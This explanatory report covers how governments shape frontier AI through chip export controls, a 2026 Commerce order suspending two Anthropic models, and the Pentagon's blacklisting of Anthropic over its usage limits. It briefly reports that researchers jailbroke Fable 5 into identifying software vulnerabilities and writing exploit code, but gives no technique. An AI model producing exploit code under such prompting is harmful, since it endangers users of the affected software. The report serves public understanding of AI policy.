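A frontier developer needs thousands of advanced processors, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Their high-speed memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that can give orders to one of these companies can keep chips from a developer in another country.

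The US government's export controls apply most widely, because almost every advanced chip factory uses American software or equipment. The foreign direct product rule extends those controls to many chips made abroad with that technology, so TSMC may need a US licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to China.

### How BIS licenses a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its authority over exports, such as a sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese cloud company.

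1. Nvidia looks up the chip on BIS's control list, which gives each sensitive product a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090.
2. It calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The strictest class starts at 4,800.
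3. It applies for a licence, naming the buyer, the final user and the purpose.
4. The State, War and Energy departments review the application and normally have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the dispute goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and, in the end, to the president.
5. BIS refuses the licence or grants it with conditions. For the H200, these include testing by an independent American laboratory and checks to keep the chips from military users. Nvidia also may not send China more than half as much of the chip's computing power as it sells to American customers.

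A company that ships without a licence faces fines, and its employees can go to prison for up to 20 years.

A chip can also fall into the strictest class because of its density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added this test to stop buyers from getting around the limit with more, smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits. BIS restricted it anyway in April 2025 by writing privately to Nvidia, then let sales resume that summer.

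BIS can restrict customers as well as products. When it puts a company on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send that company American goods and usually cannot get one. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones (Wiley Rein, *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"*, 2025). Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

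### 880,000 approvals and no deliveries

From 2023, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. After the administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, BIS began reviewing applications for chips of that class case by case.

By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, though both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all 880,000 were as fast as an H200, they would be enough for 55 clusters, each able to train the first section's example model in 53 days.

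None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. The licensing records stop in May, so they do not show whether any chips shipped before the halt.

BIS was also slow to list new companies. By mid-July 2026 it had added nobody to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think-tank count reported by S&P Global (2026). On 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, about a year before the listing. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

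### Renting chips in other countries

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of American chips and sold computing time to customers in China. This let Chinese companies use advanced chips they could not buy. The arrangement looked legal because BIS had long advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything to the user.

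Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter has this knowledge, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

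The limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200 chips

Training the 400-billion-parameter example model on 758 chips would take about three years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad for experiments and small models, but not enough to finish a frontier training run in a useful time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low".

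Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions, is exempt. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for preapproved companies.

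The rule could face two legal challenges. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access but which Congress has not passed. A data-centre operator could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had that power. Companies could also contest BIS's current position that a rule from October 2023 already barred much of this renting, because many of them had relied on its earlier advice. A court may accept the new limit for future contracts but refuse to punish anyone for old ones.

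In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd for a regulation that BIS issued and must enforce. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Congress may go further. As of 1 December, the year-end defence bill contained no changes to chip rules, but lawmakers were circulating text for it based on several export bills. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. A statutory ban would also prevent any president from repeating the H200 decision without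 Congress.

### The June order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

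On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

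#### The legal basis

This was an "is informed" letter, the same tool BIS had used for the H20. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers on which Lutnick relied:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
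- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second power is a poor fit for the order because it concerns particular users in particular countries, while the order covered Canadian nurses as well as Russian intelligence officers. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Such letters normally deal with specific customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

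It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers send questions to its computers and receive answers, but the model stays on those computers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export law. The department's best argument is probably that the answers can be sensitive technology, for instance a working method of breaking into a widely used program. That argument would justify controls on certain answers more easily than on every conversation with the model.

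On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the act requires for emerging technologies, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They also asked whether other companies' models could do the same things.

#### Who decided, and on what evidence

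Lutnick signed the order, but the president's advisers, including Bessent, Wiles and Sacks, fought over the policy. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the department's testing centre, then called CAISI, which seems to have had little influence on the decision.

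The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

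Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but its claim is easier to check than the government's because it named the models it had tested, while the government has not published its technical evidence. From the public evidence, the jailbreak looks too minor to justify recalling a model worldwide, although officials may have worried more about what the next jailbreak would make possible.

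#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

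Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, help from its technical staff and a large amount of computing power.

No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

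### Controlling models by private letter

The June order showed that the Commerce Department can take an American company's hosted model off the market within hours, even for American users, if the company cannot separate its customers by nationality. No other federal body has used such a power over a model. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned the committee that BIS could restrict other models if their developers avoided the voluntary testing in the June executive order.

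Developers have no published standard for judging whether they will receive a similar letter. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a public control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed it in the November rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and list models with those features in its temporary category for new technologies. That would give companies fair warning and judges something definite to review.

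The department could do much less about open weights, because American export law generally does not cover technology already published for anyone to use. A private letter therefore works best on companies that keep their models on their own servers and monitor how people use them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants it to rest on a transparent statutory process, which Congress would have to create. Until then, the government can act quickly in an emergency, but a company's treatment may depend on its relationship with the administration. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon when the letter arrived.

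### China's Commerce Ministry and the customs gate

China's Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, and it has borrowed several American methods. Since August 2023, exporters have needed a license from the ministry to ship gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and optical equipment. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium. In April 2025, the ministry extended the license requirement to seven rare-earth metals.

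That October the ministry announced controls on foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, with individual review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. The controls copied the idea behind the foreign direct product rule. The ministry suspended them for a year in the same round of bargaining that led BIS to suspend its ownership rule. Both governments therefore treat these controls partly as something to trade.

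The Commerce Ministry can also influence foreign purchases of Chinese AI companies. In 2020 it helped add personalised recommendation algorithms to a list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave the Chinese government a veto over any sale of TikTok that included its algorithm. In January 2026 the ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export and investment law. In October 2026 it proposed requiring licences for the weights of advanced models. The requirement would cover even open releases, which American law mostly does not restrict.

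Other Chinese agencies discourage companies from buying foreign chips, usually without publishing a rule. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That September the agency reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The market regulator has accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law. Officials have reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly turned away Nvidia's H200, before the government let some companies order it.

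This pressure probably partly explains why none of the 880,000 approved chips had been delivered by May. The Chinese government wants its developers to have enough computing power, but it also wants Huawei to have customers, and every H200 a Chinese company buys makes the second aim harder to achieve.

### The Netherlands and chip-making machines

The European Commission maintains a common list of sensitive goods, but each member state issues its own licences and can add controls on public security grounds. The Dutch government is the most important of these licensing authorities for AI because ASML is in the Netherlands. Its foreign ministry sets the policy, and a customs office handles applications.

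ASML makes two main kinds of machine for printing advanced circuits: extreme ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers use for the finest circuits, and an older type, deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government has not allowed extreme ultraviolet machines to go to China, so ASML has never delivered one there. In September 2023 the government also began to require export licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and it extended this to more models a year later.

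American officials had pressed for these limits. When BIS in turn tightened its own equipment rules in October 2023, it appeared to be trying to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS can claim authority over a Dutch machine that contains American parts, but enforcement is much easier when the Dutch government agrees. Dutch ministers have to weigh cooperating against the sales of their country's most valuable company and the risk of Chinese retaliation.

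### Britain's export unit and its power over takeovers

In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Joint Unit handles export licences for the Department for Business and Trade, with advice from the foreign and defence ministries. Britain makes few advanced chips but is home to Arm, whose processor designs other companies license. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to sell its fastest designs to Alibaba because it expected the British and American governments to refuse permission. The unit has no export controls specific to AI models.

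The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives the government stronger powers. Anyone who wants to acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI and advanced computing hardware, must tell the government first. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office assesses the deal, and a minister can block it, impose conditions or order the buyer to sell. In November 2022 ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, more than a year after it had taken full control.

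The act also covers intellectual property. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could use the same power to block a foreign takeover of a British AI laboratory, but not to control how an American developer releases its models.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers say they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. Other developers have needed chips enough to rent them abroad or buy smuggled ones at a premium. Yet the American testing centre put GLM-5.2 only about six months behind the best American models. The controls could explain that gap, but so could differences in talent, data or the habit of learning from American releases.

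Smuggling weakens the controls without defeating them. According to the *Congressional Letter on Nvidia AI Chips* from Rep. Amo's office, US prosecutors described a ring that dealt in at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, about a third of the cluster in the training example. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China the previous year. The range is wide because nobody counts successful smuggling. Even the upper end is well below the 880,000 chips that BIS approved.

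China's own production of AI chips is still limited. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, most of them for customers in China. The licences approved by May 2026 would have allowed more than four times that number of chips, many of them faster than Huawei's. In the longer term the controls may help Huawei by giving Chinese companies a reason to adapt their software to its chips. BIS has tried to hold Huawei back outside China too. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

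The chip controls have probably delayed Chinese developers' best models by months rather than years. They have been a greater obstacle to work that needs many chips at once, such as running large numbers of experiments or serving millions of users. The equipment controls are likely to stay effective for longer. A courier can carry a few chips in a suitcase, but an extreme ultraviolet machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs regular attention from ASML's engineers. Without such machines, Chinese factories have to make advanced chips by slower methods that waste more of each silicon wafer, however much the government spends.

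## Defence ministries and other government buyers

A government that buys AI can influence a developer even without the power to regulate it. It can insist on contract terms and security checks, ask for a special version of a model or early access to a new one, or exclude a supplier and tell its contractors to do the same. Anthropic, for example, was already in court with the Pentagon over the terms of a contract when the export order of June 2026 arrived.

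Selling to the military takes long preparation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance. It also built separate models for national security agencies, called Claude Gov, with a usage policy that allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Requirements like these mostly affect the version that a developer sells to the government.

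### The Pentagon's AI offices

The Department of War's central AI office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since 13 November 2026. Before that it was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon formed in late 2021 by merging several smaller units. Its programmes and contracts continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Cameron Stanley runs the office and reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Stanley previously worked at Amazon's cloud business and led the military's Project Maven.

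The office supports GenAI.mil, where military staff can use several companies' models, and the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps commanders find targets. It signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The department committed just under $2 million of OpenAI's maximum at signing. A year later it gave Accenture, a consulting and technology company, an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform, more than the maximum value of the four developers' agreements combined.

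The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that only $200 million of this was specifically for AI and automation. Much of the rest was for drones, ships and ground vehicles that can operate without a crew.

### NSPM-11 and the rules on autonomous weapons

Under NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, the department must reform its purchasing to adopt frontier models faster. It must also help set up exchanges for national security agencies to share data and models. The Energy Department must commission high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work, according to Horizon.

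Under the memorandum, the NSA's AI security centre is also to form partnerships with willing developers to protect their technology, including against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their model's answers. The centre could help them vet staff, secure data centres and look for weaknesses in their models. A developer worried about foreign spies may value this help more than a modest contract, and could become more reluctant to quarrel with the Pentagon if it works closely with the NSA.

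NSPM-11 also requires a review of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each strike, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before the military uses them, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

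The department can rewrite the directive without approval from Congress, so a use that is forbidden today may be allowed next year. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore gives a developer little lasting protection on this subject.

### Rules and prices for civilian agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, also sets purchasing rules for civilian agencies. In a memorandum of April 2025, it told them to favour American AI, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. A second memorandum, in December 2025, requires the language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documents describing the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. Developers publish most of this already, so the rules probably require more changes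 to contracts than to models. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. A month later, xAI offered its products for 42 cents. The developers set these prices to get civil servants used to their products, and perhaps to win some goodwill from the administration. The low prices save agencies money in the first year but could leave them paying much more once their staff depend on a particular model. OMB's rules on single suppliers are meant to prevent this.

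### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company said AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

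Under Secretary Michael later told the court that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that was their proposal, the department had good reason to reject it, because having to call a supplier during a battle could delay military action. But Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits, and the company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

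Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

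### From ultimatum to blacklist

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and went beyond it, writing that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes, and his chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days.

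Other agencies acted quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its government platform, the Treasury and State Department stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic test its models for nuclear dangers, issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences.

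Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to April news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. This conduct makes it hard to believe that officials saw the company as a likely saboteur. It seems more likely that they wanted the technology and were angry about the conditions.

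### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic sued over each designation in a separate court on 9 March. The statutes are similar, but differences in their wording decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
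| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and both directives | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no statute let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with the company. The government's reasoning consisted of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court the government largely dropped this claim, because Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.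 It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version, though the Pentagon tests each version before use. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might not work when needed. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s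 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its military usage policy by technical means. Lin said it could not and called the policy a purely contractual limit, whereas the majority said the company could enforce its terms through training. Both are partly right, because Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon already runs but could train the next one to refuse. The majority's reading is too broad, however, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

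The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* presents the government's best argument, which is that a vendor that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk whether or not it intends sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk, since a buyer who dislikes a product's terms can decline to buy it.

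Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, preferably by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

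For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies may use it, as may contractors on other projects. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, only the two narrower limits were still in dispute when the talks failed.

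### What the Chinese military buys

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its Equipment Development Department oversees weapons purchases, and its Science and Technology Commission guides early research. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Communist Party wants private companies and universities to supply the military alongside the state-owned arms makers. Corruption has been an obstacle. Li Shangfu ran the equipment department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister, but the party expelled him in 2024 over bribery.

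Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publish many unclassified tenders and contract awards online, and researchers at CSET have studied them twice. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It found that only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on American sanctions or export-control lists. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and analysed the 338 organisations that had won at least two. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the biggest individual winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were newer kinds of supplier with no reported state ownership, most of them founded after 2010.

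These studies are good evidence that the PLA buys from a wide range of companies, but poor evidence of how much it spends on frontier models. The notices leave out classified purchases, and a count of contracts gives a small order the same weight as a large one.

In 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Since both companies publish model weights, a military contractor can build on their models without buying anything from them or asking their permission. A Chinese developer that wanted to impose limits like Anthropic's would have no practical way to enforce them, and it would be defying the Communist Party, which controls both the army and the regulators.

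### Britain and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence mostly buys AI from software and cloud companies. In September 2025 it agreed a £400 million cloud contract with Google, and that December it gave the American data company Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding. A ministry directive from 2024 requires defence AI projects to assess ethical risks and name a senior person responsible for them.

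The British government has also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These describe possible cooperation in areas such as public services and safety research, but they are not purchases and do not bind either side. Actual orders have been smaller. In October 2025, for instance, the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 staff. The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers exclude suppliers by putting them on a debarment list for national security reasons.

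In the European Union, member states are responsible for defence buying. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a military system also has a civilian use, the act covers that use. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to armed forces and the public still has its usual obligations to the AI Office. France's defence ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral that lets the armed forces use the company's models.

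EU institutions have more influence over research money. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, and its rules exclude lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. This exclusion is similar to one of the limits that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic.

### Bans on Chinese models

The US Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal systems. Australia and Taiwan also banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. According to Yeni Şafak, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called on 20 November 2026 for a wider American ban covering all Chinese-developed models in government systems and federal contract work. They also want Chinese models removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but Congress has enacted neither proposal.

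In a seven-month investigation, the committees found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on one from China's Moonshot AI. They did not establish that using Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at the companies they examined. The case for a ban therefore rests on harm the models might cause, which is a reasonable concern for a power station's control software but a weaker one for a customer support chatbot.

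A ban would be hard to enforce, because a product's name may not reveal which model it was built on. The committees therefore propose a list of components for each AI system. The cost would fall mostly on American companies such as Anysphere, which would have to replace the underlying model or give up federal work. Chinese developers give many of their models away, so they would lose little direct revenue.

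### Whether governments are large enough customers

Governments are small customers for a frontier developer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the annualised revenue of more than $5 billion that the company reported in August 2025, soon after signing. On 19 November 2026, while still on the blacklist, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the contract's total ceiling.

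A company excluded from government work can lose much more than a contract. Anthropic told Judge Lin that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government did not rebut this. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the maximum yearly value of the agreement. Hegseth's ban on all dealings between military contractors and Anthropic could have done even more harm, because Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and both sell to the Pentagon. Lin's ruling removed that threat, but not the narrower ban on Claude in defence work.

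These pressures have changed developers' terms of use more clearly than their models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the talks, before Hegseth threatened it, and kept the last two even after the blacklisting. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the agreement allowed all lawful uses and tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

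There is little evidence that government buyers have changed how developers train or test the models they sell to everyone else. That could change if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, since it treats a refusal trained into a model as a possible security risk. Anthropic could hold out because it had many other customers and investors willing to fund it. A smaller developer that relied on defence contracts would find that much harder.

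## Public research funders and government computing

Governments are small customers for frontier developers, and most government computers are now small by industry standards. Public money paid for much of the research behind modern AI. For example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Air Force supported early work on reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that developers use on their best models. Companies took over training the largest models because they could raise tens of billions of dollars for chips. Public funders can still influence safety research, scientific uses of AI, the supply of trained researchers, shared computing, and sites and power for data centres.

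### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department runs it through its 17 national laboratories, several of which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Horizon notes that these machines were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

More than 15 agencies have together committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The total combines research awards, future funding competitions, datasets and the use of laboratories, rather than coming from a single new fund. The Pentagon expected to provide over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the following year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy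 Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

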